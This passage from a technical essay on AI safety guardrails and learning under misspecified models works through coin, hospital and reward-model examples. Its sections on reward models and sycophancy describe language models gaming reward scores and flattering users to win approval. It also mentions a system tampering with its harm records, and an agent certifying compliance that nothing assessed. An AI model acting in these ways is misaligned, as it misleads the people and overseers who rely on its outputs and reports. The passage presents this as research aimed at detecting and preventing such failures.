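More caution delays the problem but doesn't prevent it. The next table gives the shortest record of half heads and half tails that makes each agent bet if it starts with equal weights.

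| Agent | Tosses needed |
|---|---|
| Averages over the two models | 12 |
| 90% supermajority rule | 18 |
| Unanimity rule, drops models with a weight below 1% | 34 |
| Unanimity rule, drops models below 1 in 10,000 | 68 |
| Unanimity rule, drops models below 1 in a million | 102 |
| Unanimity rule, never drops a model | never bets |

Chance affects how long the low model stays ahead. After 100 tosses, the odds still favour it if 43 or fewer landed heads, which happens about 10% of the time with a fair coin. By 1,000 tosses, the chance that the low model is still ahead is below 1 in 10,000.

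The agent learns to take a losing bet whenever the true chance of heads is between about 44% and 60%, so the example doesn't depend on a carefully chosen coin either. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) has a similar case, where the models put the chance of heads at 0.9 and 0.4 and the true chance is 0.6. The agent can bet 1 on heads, bet 1 on tails or stay out. Its belief settles on 0.4, so it bets on tails and loses 0.2 per toss on average, when it could have stayed out and lost nothing.

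Fifty heads in 100 tosses would be very surprising under the high model, and a test of that model on its own could show that it fits the data poorly. Bayes's rule doesn't include such a test, because it only compares the models with each other.

### A guardrail that keeps several theories

Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail meant to prevent an agent from dropping a warning too early. It keeps the more probable theories, and keeps more of them when α is lower. It blocks an action if any of these theories puts the chance of harm above a limit C. If α is low enough, the highest of their estimates is very probably at least as high as the true risk.

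The proof of this harm bound shows why the true theory is needed. It uses the probability that a false theory gave to the whole record, divided by the probability that the true theory gave to it. This ratio starts at 1, and if the true theory produces the data, it doesn't grow on average, whatever the false theory is and even if the observations aren't independent. By Ville's inequality, a 1939 result, a positive quantity like this has at most a 1 in K chance of ever reaching K times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share that never makes money on average, so nobody has more than a 1 in K chance of multiplying their money by K. The inequality also applies to the inverse of the true theory's weight, so with probability at least 1 − δ, this weight never falls below δ times its starting value. If α is below that level, the guardrail then never drops the true theory.

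The coin shows how this fails when the truth is missing. If the low model were true, a toss would multiply the odds against it by an average of

0.2 × 3.5 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 1.

With the real coin, the average is

0.5 × 3.5 + 0.5 × 0.375 ≈ 1.94.

Ville's inequality no longer applies to the low model, and any fixed α above zero eventually excludes it.

The simulation in the previous section used an "exploding bandit", a slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are either present or absent, and a hidden list determines which features count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that count, and each pull adds some random noise. The agent sees the features but has to learn the hidden list from its rewards, and it tends to pull the arms it expects to give the highest reward. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode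 ends. This design is meant to imitate a conflict between profit and safety. An episode also ends after 25 pulls or if the guardrail blocks all ten arms.

Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail and compared deaths and rewards:

- With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few deaths and little reward.
- With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and deaths were frequent. The agent earned more up to a point, but with the limit C at 10%, early deaths began to reduce its reward.
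- With α in between, the results resembled those of a simpler guardrail that averages the chance of harm over all theories. Sometimes the α guardrail had more deaths and less reward than the simpler one, and sometimes the reverse.
- A guardrail that knew the true theory had almost no deaths when C was small enough, but many when C was 10%. If each of 25 pulls has a 10% chance of an explosion, the chance of at least one is about 93%.

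So the agent was very cautious when the theorem's protection applied, and relaxing α gave no clear advantage over plain averaging. The experiment can't show what happens under misspecification, because the agent's candidates always included the true list.

Bengio and colleagues also discuss a case in which the records become wrong. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the system records harm. As long as the recording works, the two make identical predictions, so no amount of data can separate them. If the recording breaks, the data match the second theory, and Bayes's rule shifts weight away from the theory that is right about harm. Their partial answer is to use a low α, so that the guardrail very probably keeps both theories until the first failure. If the correct theory counts tampering with the records as harmful, the system could then avoid the first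 instance of tampering.

### The nearest theory can't stand in for the true one

Bengio and colleagues note that their convergence result for independent data can be extended to a set that lacks the truth by putting the theories nearest to the truth in its place. The combined weight of these theories then tends to 1, as in Berk's result. The harm bound does not hold under the same substitution.

Suppose a hospital has two theories about a drug. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that liver failure and recovery are independent.

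| | Recovery | Liver failure | KL divergence from the truth, per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory A | 70% | 0.1% | 0.014 |
| Theory B | 50% | 1% | 0.082 |
| Truth | 70% | 1% | 0 |

The hospital refuses any drug with more than a 0.5% risk of liver failure. While the guardrail keeps theory B, it blocks the drug. After 300 patients, of whom 210 recover and 3 have liver failure, the odds favour theory A by about 770 million to 1. The guardrail has converged on theory A, as expected, because theory A is the nearest to the truth. But it now puts the risk of liver failure at 0.1%, when the true risk is 1%, and permits the drug. Theory B lost its weight because it was wrong about recovery, even though it had the risk of liver failure exactly right.

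When the nearest theory is substituted for the true one, the proof of the harm bound shows only that the highest estimate of harm is at least the nearest theory's estimate. That helps only if that estimate is high enough, and being nearest in KL divergence doesn't ensure that it is. The risk of underestimation is greatest for rare harms, because they contribute little to the total divergence.

### Disagreement can fade without anyone finding the truth

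The agents so far start with one set of weights. A more cautious agent might keep several sets of starting weights, update each separately, and judge every action by the least favourable set. Marinacci and Massari (2019), in *Learning from ambiguous and misspecified models*, study when such an agent's "ambiguity", the spread between the most and least favourable expected values, disappears. If every set of weights gives each model some minimum share, the ambiguity disappears whenever one model has the lowest average KL divergence from the truth. They describe this condition as much weaker than learning the truth.

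In one of their examples, people draw balls from an urn, putting each back. The agent believes that either one third or two thirds of the balls are white, but the true share is three fifths. All its sets of weights settle on two thirds. This form of caution would not help the coin agent either. Even if its most pessimistic weights start with 99.9% on the low model, the bet looks favourable under them after 62 evenly split tosses.

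Ambiguity can persist if two models fit equally well. If half the balls are white, models that put the share at one third and two thirds are equally far from the truth, and Marinacci and Massari show that the disagreement never fades. Bengio and colleagues describe what happens to a single set of weights in such a case. If a coin is fair and two models put the chance of heads at 0.3 and 0.7, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.7 model by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3. The logarithm of the odds then follows a random walk, and each model's weight comes arbitrarily close to 0 and to 1 infinitely often. An agent that drops models with low weights and readmits them when they recover would switch between betting and refusing for ever.

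Exact ties are rare in a short list of models for independent data, but Marinacci and Massari are reluctant to conclude that ambiguity usually fades in practice. They point to stock returns, where no single best model has emerged after decades of data. Lasting disagreement among the models is better for a cautious agent, because when it fades, the agent loses its reason for caution even if the remaining model is poor.

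### When the agent's actions produce the data

The coin falls the same way whether or not the agent bets. In most problems, an agent's choices determine what it sees. Esponda and Pouzo therefore weight each action's KL divergence by how often the agent takes that action. They define a Berk–Nash equilibrium as a pattern of behaviour that meets two conditions:

- the behaviour is the best choice given the agent's belief;
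- the belief includes only models that best fit the data which that behaviour produces.

They prove that if an agent's behaviour settles down, it settles on such an equilibrium. The proof adds small random changes to the payoffs. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) shows that even when an agent's behaviour never settles, its belief still roughly concentrates on the models that best fit the mix of actions taken so far.

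One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples is a firm that can charge a price of 2 or 10. It sells an average of 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price earns 68 and the high price 20. The firm assumes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but it underestimates how steep the line can be. If it always charges 2, its best-fitting line predicts sales of 10 at the high price, which would earn 100, so it raises the price. If it always charges 10, every line that fits predicts that the low price would earn more, so it cuts the price. In the only equilibrium, the firm charges the high price in one period out of 36 and never learns that the low price earns more.

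A unanimity agent can fall into a similar pattern. Suppose a hospital has two models of how many patients in 100 will recover.

| | Existing treatment | New drug |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 65 | 40 |
| Model 2 | 52 | 70 |
| Truth | 55 | 45 |

Model 1 counts against the drug, so the hospital keeps the existing treatment and collects data only on that. After 1,000 patients with 550 recoveries, the odds favour model 2 by about 270 million to 1. The hospital drops model 1 and adopts the drug, and ten fewer patients in every 100 recover. The hospital had no new evidence about the drug, because nobody had tried it. Model 1 was its only warning against the drug, and the hospital dropped that model because its prediction for the existing treatment was too optimistic.

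If the hospital drops model 1 permanently, it always uses the drug. If it can readmit the model, the poor results from the drug eventually restore model 1's weight, and the hospital goes back to the existing treatment. The data from that treatment then count against model 1 again. In the long run, about 13% of patients get the drug, which is the share at which the two models fit equally well.

A wrong model can still lead to the right decision. Esponda and Pouzo compare two taxpayers whose tax rates rise with income but who both believe that the rate on extra income is constant. One takes the average rate as the rate on extra income and works too hard. The other fits a straight line to the tax bills, without requiring zero tax at zero income. If income shocks are normally distributed, this taxpayer estimates the average rate on extra income correctly. The choice of how much to work depends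 on that rate, so this taxpayer works the right amount.

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to language models that flatter their users. There, the AI system either flatters the user by agreeing or gives an honest correction, and it learns from approval. It wrongly assumes that the approval rates for flattering and honest answers add up to 100%. Suppose that users approve of 60% of flattering answers and 80% of honest ones. A system that always flatters sees 60% approval, infers that honesty would get 40%, and keeps flattering. Honesty is the only stable outcome if users approve of more than half of the honest answers and fewer than half of the flattering ones. Xu and colleagues report that experiments on six families of language models reproduced the predicted pattern. The mathematical result depends on the assumption about the two rates, because a system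 that could learn them separately would choose honesty in the example above.

### Learn more slowly

Bervoets and colleagues study an agent that moves only part of the way towards each Bayesian update:

new weights = (1 − γ) × old weights + γ × Bayesian update.

They prove that when the fraction γ shrinks as observations accumulate, for example as 1/n, the agent's predictions converge to those of the best-fitting mixture of its models, whereas a Bayesian agent ends up with the best single model. In the coin example, the weights settle at 0.4 on the low model and 0.6 on the high one, which gives the true 50%. Both models keep some weight, so the unanimity rule still forbids the bet. An agent that averages over the models also refuses it.

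Slow learning also works for more realistic errors. In another of the paper's examples, an agent wrongly assumes that diet and sleep are unrelated causes of health. A Bayesian agent never finds the correct distribution, but the slow learner does, because a mixture of models in which diet and sleep are unrelated can reproduce any relation between them.

The method depends on the truth being close to some mixture. If the coin's true chance of heads were 55%, the weights would settle at 0.3 and 0.7 and the agent would still predict correctly. If it were 90%, the best mixture would be the high model alone, which would still underestimate the chance of heads. A mixture that is right about the next toss can still be wrong about a longer plan, as with the two-toss bet in the previous section. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the agent would put the chance that two tosses match at 62%, when the true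 chance is 50%.

### Trust the models less when they fit badly

Lanzani's agent updates its weights by Bayes's rule but also keeps track of how badly its best model fits. For each model m, it values an action at

the minimum, over all distributions p, of [expected payoff under p + KL(p, m)/λ].

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the model, and λ measures how much the agent worries about misspecification. The value is close to the expected payoff under m when λ is near zero, and close to the action's worst possible payoff when λ is very large. The agent then averages these values using its current weights.

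Lanzani proposes setting λ from the data. The agent finds the highest log-likelihood per observation among a much wider range of distributions, subtracts that of its best model, and divides the difference by a constant c to get λ. In the coin example, the difference approaches 0.087, the high model's KL divergence from the truth. Under the high model, the agent refuses the bet once λ exceeds about 0.35, so it stops betting in the long run if c is below about 0.25.

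Lanzani shows that for any tolerance ε, some value of c ensures that the agent's long-run average payoff is at most ε below what its safest action would earn if the worst outcome always occurred. This holds even when all the models are false. If the models are nearly right, the same c also ensures that the agent's average payoff is at most ε below that of the best action. Lanzani also shows that in some decision problems, no rule that reacts much more weakly or much more strongly to poor fit achieves both guarantees. An agent that reacts too weakly ends in one of Esponda and Pouzo's equilibria if it settles down, and one that reacts too strongly ends up planning for the worst outcome that its models allow.

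The right c depends on the decision problem. The agent needs a c of about 0.06 to refuse the bet on every coin with which it would lose. With that c, it also refuses when the true chance of heads is 90%, although the bet would gain 0.75 per toss, because a poor fit makes the agent cautious even when its models are too pessimistic. The theorem also requires that the same model fits best whatever the agent does. The hospital with two models doesn't meet this condition, because one model fits the data on the existing treatment better and the other fits the data on the drug better.

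Without that condition, a cautious agent may not settle on one policy either. Lanzani describes a central bank whose models explain the results of a conservative policy well. While the bank follows that policy, it becomes less concerned that its models are wrong, and it eventually tries a more aggressive policy. The models explain the results of that policy badly, so the bank becomes more concerned and returns to the conservative one.

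Even where the theorem applies, its floor may be very low. In the coin example, the safest action is not to bet, which always pays 0, so the agent's average loss can't exceed ε in the long run. In a hospital, the worst outcome of every treatment is that the patient doesn't recover, so the floor is no recoveries. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average, so it doesn't limit what happens while evidence of a poor fit is still building up. If one bad outcome can ruin the agent, λ may rise too late to prevent it.

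## Test the set, and judge what agreement among its models is worth

Lanzani's agent becomes more cautious when its best model fits the data badly. A more direct approach is to test each model separately and stop the agent once every model has failed. Designers also tend to trust a set of models more when its members agree. Test results and agreement are both useful evidence, but designers can't use data to detect an error about an action nobody has tried, or agreement to detect an error that all the models share.

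### Predictive checks

A predictive check measures how surprising the data would be if a given model were true. The designer picks a summary of the data, works out how it would vary under the model, and looks at where the observed value falls. Suppose the coin from the previous section lands heads 50 times in 100 tosses. Under the high model, which gives heads a 70% chance, the probability of 50 heads or fewer is about 2 in 100,000. Under the low model, which gives heads a 20% chance, the probability of 50 heads or more is about 2 in 100 billion. Both models fail the check, even though Bayes's rule puts nearly all the weight on the high one.

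Whether a model passes a check depends on which summary of the data is checked. If a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, a fair-coin model passes a check on the number of heads. It fails a check on the number of runs, which are unbroken stretches of the same result, because 100 tosses of a fair coin contain about 50 runs on average and 100 alternating tosses contain 100.

For a cautious agent, the most useful summary is usually the harm it wants to avoid. In the liver failure example, Bayes's rule favoured theory A because that theory was right about recovery, but theory A put the risk of liver failure at 0.1%. At that risk, the probability of three or more liver failures in 300 patients is only about 0.4%, so a check on liver failures alone would have exposed the error.

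Repeating a check makes false alarms more likely. With ten evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. An agent that checks forever will eventually reject even a true model, so an agent that learns continuously needs a different kind of test.

### A running test with a limit on false alarms

The designer chooses an alternative distribution q in advance, and the agent keeps track of

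evidence against model m = q(record so far) / p_m(record so far),

where p_m is the probability under m. If m is true, this ratio doesn't grow on average.

The chance that the ratio ever reaches K is then at most 1/K, by Ville's inequality, which Bengio and colleagues used for their harm bound. An agent that rejects a model when its ratio reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever rejecting a true model, however long it runs and however often it checks. If the set contains a true model, the chance of rejecting the whole set is also at most 5%, however many models it contains, because the agent would have to reject the true one too.

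If the true coin is fair and the alternative is also a fair coin, the logarithm of the evidence grows by an average of 0.223 per toss against the low model and 0.087 against the high one. At those rates, it reaches the threshold of log 20, or about 3, after about 13 tosses for the low model and 34 for the high one. The odds against the low model relative to the high one reach 1,000 to 1 after about 51 tosses. If the evidence grows at its average rate, an agent that drops models at those odds should get its warning about 17 tosses before it drops the low model and starts to bet.

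Chance makes this margin unreliable. A surplus of heads counts against the low model but in favour of the high one, so the agent bets sooner and the test takes longer to reject the high model. In about 46% of sequences from a fair coin, the odds against the low model reach 1,000 to 1 before the test rejects the high model. A stricter cut-off for the odds gives the test more time.

The agent should also use the test to raise an alarm, not to remove models from the set. If it removed each model as soon as that model failed, it would drop the low model after about 13 tosses and then bet until the high model failed about 21 tosses later.

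The fair coin was a convenient alternative because the coin really was fair, but the same alternative also works for other coins. Evidence against the high model grows whenever the true chance of heads is below about 60.3%, which includes every coin on which the bet loses. If the true chance is 59%, the test needs about 274 tosses, though the bet then loses only 0.025 per toss. A designer who doesn't know which alternative to use can spread its weight evenly over all possible chances of heads. This version needs 56 evenly split tosses to reject the high model, compared with 36 for the fair coin, and by then the low model is already below 1 in 1,000.

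Rare harms take longer to detect. If the alternative puts the risk of liver failure at the true 1%, the evidence against theory A takes about 213 patients to reach 20 to 1. Theory B had the risk right, but the odds against it reach 1,000 to 1 after only about 101 patients. The hospital would need to keep theory B for at least twice as long as its weight seems to justify.

### Actions nobody has tried

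There are some errors that no test can detect. Suppose a hospital has given all its patients the existing treatment, which works equally well in two possible worlds. A new drug would cure 80 patients in 100 in the good world and 20 in 100 in the bad one. Any record the hospital could have collected so far is equally probable in both worlds, so the running test's ratio between them stays at exactly 1 however many patients the hospital has treated. Any other test also raises an alarm with the same probability in both worlds, so if it gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time in the good world, it has at most a 5% chance of detecting the bad one.

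This matters most for agents that follow the unanimity rule. They keep the status quo until the models agree, so the set can pass every test for years and still be wrong about the first new action it permits.

To escape this limit, the hospital can either try the drug on a few patients, who then bear the risk, or assume something that links the two treatments. For example, if the drug is a higher dose of the existing treatment, the hospital might assume that side effects never decrease as the dose rises. The data on the existing treatment then set a minimum for the drug's side effects, but the hospital has no data to test the assumption.

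### How many wrong models a vote can survive

If data can't settle whether a new action is safe, a designer may instead count how many models favour it. Such a count can provide a guarantee without calibrated weights or a true model in the set.

Suppose the set has n models, and at most f of them are wrong about whether an action beats the status quo. The agent takes the action only if at least k models favour it.

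1. If the action is truly no better, only the wrong models favour it, so it gets at most f votes.
2. The agent therefore never permits such an action if k is at least f + 1.
3. If the action is truly better, at least n − f models favour it.
4. The agent therefore never misses a good action if k is at most n − f.

For a set of 20 models, this gives:

| Votes required | Wrong models allowed before a harmful change can pass | Wrong models allowed before a good change can fail |
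|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10 | 9 |
| 15 | 14 | 5 |
| 18 | 17 | 2 |
| 20 | 19 | 0 |

If an agent requires all 20 models to approve a change, it accepts a bad change only if all 20 are wrong. This matches the earlier result that one sufficiently pessimistic model is enough. But one wrong model can then block a good change. An agent can guard against both errors only if fewer than half its models are wrong.

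The same argument gives a guarantee about the size of the gain. If at most f models overestimate it, at least one of the f + 1 highest estimates is not too high, so the true gain is at least the (f + 1)th highest estimate. In the example with actions A and B, the four models estimated B's gain at 1, 2, 2 and 2, and the true gain was 1.5. Three of the estimates were too high, so f is 3 and the guaranteed gain is the fourth highest estimate, which is 1. For A, all four estimates were too high, so none of them gives a valid lower bound.

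The limit f has to hold for the action the agent chooses, as in the earlier example of twenty losing actions. The more actions the agent considers, the more likely it is that enough models are wrong about one of them for it to pass.

### When the mistakes are shared

A designer seldom knows f and usually estimates it by treating the models' errors as independent. If each of 20 models has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that 15 or more are wrong is about 1 in 5.5 million. Now suppose that 5% of the time, a common cause such as an omitted variable makes all of them wrong. Each model can still be wrong 20% of the time overall, so its own error rate doesn't reveal the common cause. But the chance that a harmful action gets 15 votes is now at least 5%, and requiring all 20 votes doesn't bring it below 5%.

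Designers often look for this problem by measuring how strongly each pair of models' errors correlate. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that these pairwise correlations can't determine how often all the models fail together. For example, suppose three models are all wrong in a quarter of cases, and a different one is wrong alone in each remaining quarter. Now suppose instead that none is wrong in a quarter of cases, and a different pair is wrong in each remaining quarter. Either way, each model is wrong half the time and each pair is wrong together a quarter of the time. But all three fail together in a quarter of cases under the first pattern and never under the second.

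Chen also measured joint failure in 67 language models available in mid-2026. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted that all would fail on only 2.3%. Voting cannot recover the right answers to those 17 problems, since no model gave them. Because the count is small, the 95% interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a shared failure.

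### Programs that different people wrote

The classic evidence on shared mistakes is an experiment that the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986. Engineers had hoped to make software more reliable by running several independently written versions of a program and taking a majority vote. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same program without communicating. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every version had to pass 200 random tests before the main trial of one million random inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. A later analysis traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry.

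In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used the original specification with five coding tools, 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, whereas about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the failing programs had the same error. They computed the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them, which is sometimes smaller.

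Majority voting still helped a good deal. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 groups of three programs and found that the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. However, the groups that failed at all did so on about 416 inputs on average, almost as many as the worst group. This suggests that voting removed the unusual mistakes and left the common one. Eighteen programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times each, and 5,406 groups contain at least two of them. That is close to the 5,452 groups that failed, as we would expect if those eighteen programs share the common mistake.

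The admission tests couldn't have prevented this. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million passes 200 random tests about 92% of the time.

Designers can try to avoid shared mistakes by building models in different ways. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared several ways to do this. Twelve language models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. Voting among five solutions raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When all five solutions came from the same language model, voting gave 24% of the improvement expected from independent failures. Changing the programming language helped less than changing the model, and changing the prompt made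 almost no difference. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed values.

These results are a reason not to pad a model set with variants of one model. Twenty versions with different settings may satisfy a rule that requires 15 votes out of 20, but they could all share the original's mistakes. A cautious agent most needs a dissenting vote when an input is unusual for all of them.

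### Panels of language models

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a unanimous verdict is worth. Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The 1,000 test items each had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

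9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on about 9.1% of those, or one in 11. A designer who assumed the judges were independent would have expected about one in 10,000. People often disagree about such sentences, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings.

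The value of unanimity also depends on whether the models err in the same direction. AI agents that have to follow rules must decide which conditions a few lines of code can check, such as keeping logs for 24 months, and which need judgement, such as giving an "adequate" disclosure. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) studied how four language models from three companies (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) sorted conditions into these two groups. An agent that wrongly treats a condition as checkable may certify that it complied with a rule when nothing has assessed whether it did.

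The table covers 231 conditions from the EU AI Act and US financial guidance, and 73 from the rules of a working credit agent. The first three rows show how often a "checkable" verdict was right.

| | Regulatory text | Credit agent's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Calling every condition checkable | 66% | 67% |
| At least three of four models agree | 93.7% | 83.0% |
| All four agree | 97.0% | 82.9% |
| Share of checkable conditions that all four identify | 21% | 69% |

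On synthetic rules with known answers, unanimous verdicts were right 99.2% of the time. On regulatory text, two of the models tended to call too many conditions checkable and the other two too few, so a unanimous "checkable" required agreement from the two that used the label too rarely. On the credit agent's rules, all four leaned towards "checkable", and requiring four votes instead of three reduced the number of accepted conditions from 53 to 41 without improving accuracy. GPT-4o was the least inclined of the four to call conditions checkable on regulatory text but the most inclined on the agent's rules, so a designer couldn't have relied on one cautious model to prevent false "checkable" verdicts.

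The samples are small, with one error in 33 accepted conditions behind the 97.0% and seven in 41 behind the 82.9%, so chance could explain part of the gap. A language model also supplied the reference labels for the regulatory text. The four models are old by now, but when Rhodes added a newer reasoning model, the set of unanimous verdicts stayed the same. The newer model wrongly called 92% of the judgement conditions in the credit agent's rules checkable.

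### Reward models under pressure

An agent that searches for the action with the best score is in effect searching for errors, because an overrated action is more likely to win, whereas a panel that sorts a fixed list of rules faces only the errors that happen to come up. Reward models are the best-studied case of such a search. Developers train them on people's choices between answers to score how much people would like a new answer, then select or train a language model to get high scores. If the language model gets them without giving better answers, researchers call this reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as a problem of decision-making under misspecification. A reward model can fit all its training data and still be unreliable for the kinds of answer that the search will produce.

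Coste, Anwar and colleagues applied the maxmin rule to this problem in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and scored each answer by the lowest of the five scores. They treated the score from a much larger reward model as the true one. When they selected the best of up to 12,500 answers, the true score never started to fall as the number of answers grew. With 25% of the training labels deliberately wrong, it did fall when they averaged the five scores instead. When they trained the language model on the lowest score, they also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

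Coste and colleagues explain that the lowest score is safe as long as at least one reward model doesn't overestimate the true reward. This is the same condition that the maxmin floor required earlier. Their experiment made the condition easier to meet, because the "true" reward came from the same model that had labelled the training data. Any quirks that human raters share would have counted as part of the true reward.

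Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences and reached a less favourable conclusion. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models by fine-tuning five times from each of five separate pretraining runs. The models were almost equally accurate on held-out data, with a standard deviation under one percentage point on the two tasks with preference data. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. This difference did not show up on the held-out data because it contained few answers like those this selection favoured.

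Combining five reward models worked better than using one, especially when the five came from different pretraining runs. In one summarisation test, answers selected by a single reward model beat unoptimised answers 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with five models from one pretraining run and 90% with five from different runs. On this task, the lowest-score rule was slightly better than averaging for small reward models, but Eisenstein and colleagues found it worse than the alternatives overall.

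Some reward hacks received high scores from all five reward models, so even the lowest of the five scores was too high. About 8% of the answers in a chat assistant's training data contained lists, but after training against the reward models, roughly half of its answers did. A summarising model doubled the length of its summaries. Another model, trained for factual accuracy, wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers.

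A larger ensemble doesn't remove a bias that all its models share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as the number of reward models grows, a language model trained on their average approaches the one that would be best for their long-run average score. A shared bias remains in that score, so the language model ends up optimised for it.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the scores themselves can't reveal a shared error. Write each judge's score for an answer as

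score = true quality + shared error + the judge's own error.

If an answer's true quality is one point lower and the judges' shared error is one point higher, every score and every difference between judges stays the same, so the two cases can't be told apart, like the two worlds with the untried drug. An experiment compared ways of combining the scores of five judges to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. No method, including taking the lowest score, reliably chose better answers than a plain average. The test could have missed a real difference, because the small model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems.

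### Check agreement against something outside the panel

Agreement among the models can't reveal an error they share, so a designer needs evidence from outside the panel. The simplest source is a set of cases with known answers, which the designer can use to count how often all the models are wrong on the same case. For Chen's 330 problems, a cautious designer would use the upper end of the interval for that rate, 8.1%, much as Akewar and Ranjan add a miss probability to their bound. The figure applies only to similar cases, and small changes can matter. When Chen removed the multiple-choice options from a set of graduate-level science questions, the rate at which every model failed rose to 12.7%.

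Another language model is a poor substitute for known answers. Rhodes wrote a check for each condition in the EU AI Act and accepted the condition if the check agreed with a language model acting as judge. Checks that agreed with the judge more often on one set of cases also agreed with it more often on new cases, from 30% in the lowest group to 77% in the highest. But the share of conditions that were truly checkable didn't rise steadily with agreement, apparently because the judge had the same bias as the panel.

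Rhodes then stopped relying on models' judgments and tested how the checks behaved. The system had to be able to read a check's inputs from records that the agent couldn't edit. The result also had to change when someone altered those inputs, and stay the same when only the wording changed. On the credit agent's rules, these tests rejected five of the seven conditions that the panel had unanimously but wrongly accepted. They accepted only 20 conditions in total, compared with the panel's 41, and three of the 20 were still wrong.

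Afrin and Shihab propose comparing the panel with two measures of quality whose errors are unrelated, such as an exact answer key and a different kind of judge. From these they derive an upper limit on how far a search can exploit the panel's errors. In their test on mathematics problems, they estimated this limit from 80 pairs of answers, and it was no better than assuming the largest error the scoring scale allowed. They estimate that a useful limit would take about 100,000 pairs.

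## Promise to match the best model in the set instead of the truth

Every guarantee so far compares the agent's results with the truth, so each one needs an assumption about how the models relate to the truth. Learning theorists also study a weaker promise, in what they call the agnostic setting, that the agent will do about as well as the best model in its set, however good or bad that model is. This promise needs no such assumption.

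The clearest results concern classifiers that may decline to answer. For example, a hospital might want to know, for each patient, whether a new drug would work better than the existing treatment. A hypothesis is a model that answers yes or no for every possible patient. The agent has a set of hypotheses and a record of past patients for whom the hospital knows the right answer. For each new patient, the agent either answers or abstains, and if it abstains, the patient gets the existing treatment.

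### If one hypothesis is perfect

In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) assume that one hypothesis in the set is right about every patient. Their agent drops each hypothesis that is wrong about any past patient, and answers only when all the remaining ones agree. It never drops the perfect hypothesis, so every answer it gives matches that hypothesis and is correct.

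They also prove that no rule with this guarantee can answer more often. If a rule answered when two surviving hypotheses disagreed, the hypothesis it contradicted might be the perfect one. So an agent that answers whenever a supermajority of the surviving hypotheses agree can't promise zero errors.

The remaining question is how often the agent abstains. If new patients come from the same source as the m past ones, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of patients on whom it abstains is at most

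(K × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m,

where K is the number of hypotheses. With 20 hypotheses, 1,000 past patients and δ at 5%, this is 1.7%. With 1,000 hypotheses it is 70%. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that no bound for all finite sets can be better by more than a constant factor.

With infinitely many hypotheses, the agent may have to abstain on every case, however much data it has. In one example, the cases are points on two arcs that bulge towards each other, and the hypotheses are straight lines that separate the two groups. For almost any new point, some line fits all the past data but puts that point on the wrong side. With more ordinary data, drawn from a mixture of Gaussian distributions, the agent abstains less and less as it collects more data.

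### If every hypothesis makes mistakes

This rule breaks down without a perfect hypothesis. One that errs on 5% of patients has only a 0.6% chance of being right about 100 in a row, so the agent would soon drop even a good one. El-Yaniv and Wiener, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, therefore drop a hypothesis only when it is clearly worse than the best:

1. Find the hypothesis with the lowest error rate on the past cases, the front-runner.
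2. Keep every hypothesis whose error rate on those cases is within a margin of the front-runner's.
3. Answer if all the hypotheses kept agree, and abstain otherwise.

The margin is 2σ, where

σ = 2 × √(2 × (d × ln(2em/d) + ln(8/δ)) / m).

Here m is again the number of past cases, δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and e is about 2.718. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible the hypotheses are. It is the largest number of cases that the hypotheses can sort into two groups in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, d is 3.

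The formula makes it very likely that error rates on past cases are within σ of the true rates. Call the hypothesis with the lowest true error rate the best one. The proof then has three steps:

- The best hypothesis's error rate on past cases is at most its true rate plus σ.
- Its true rate is at most the front-runner's true rate.
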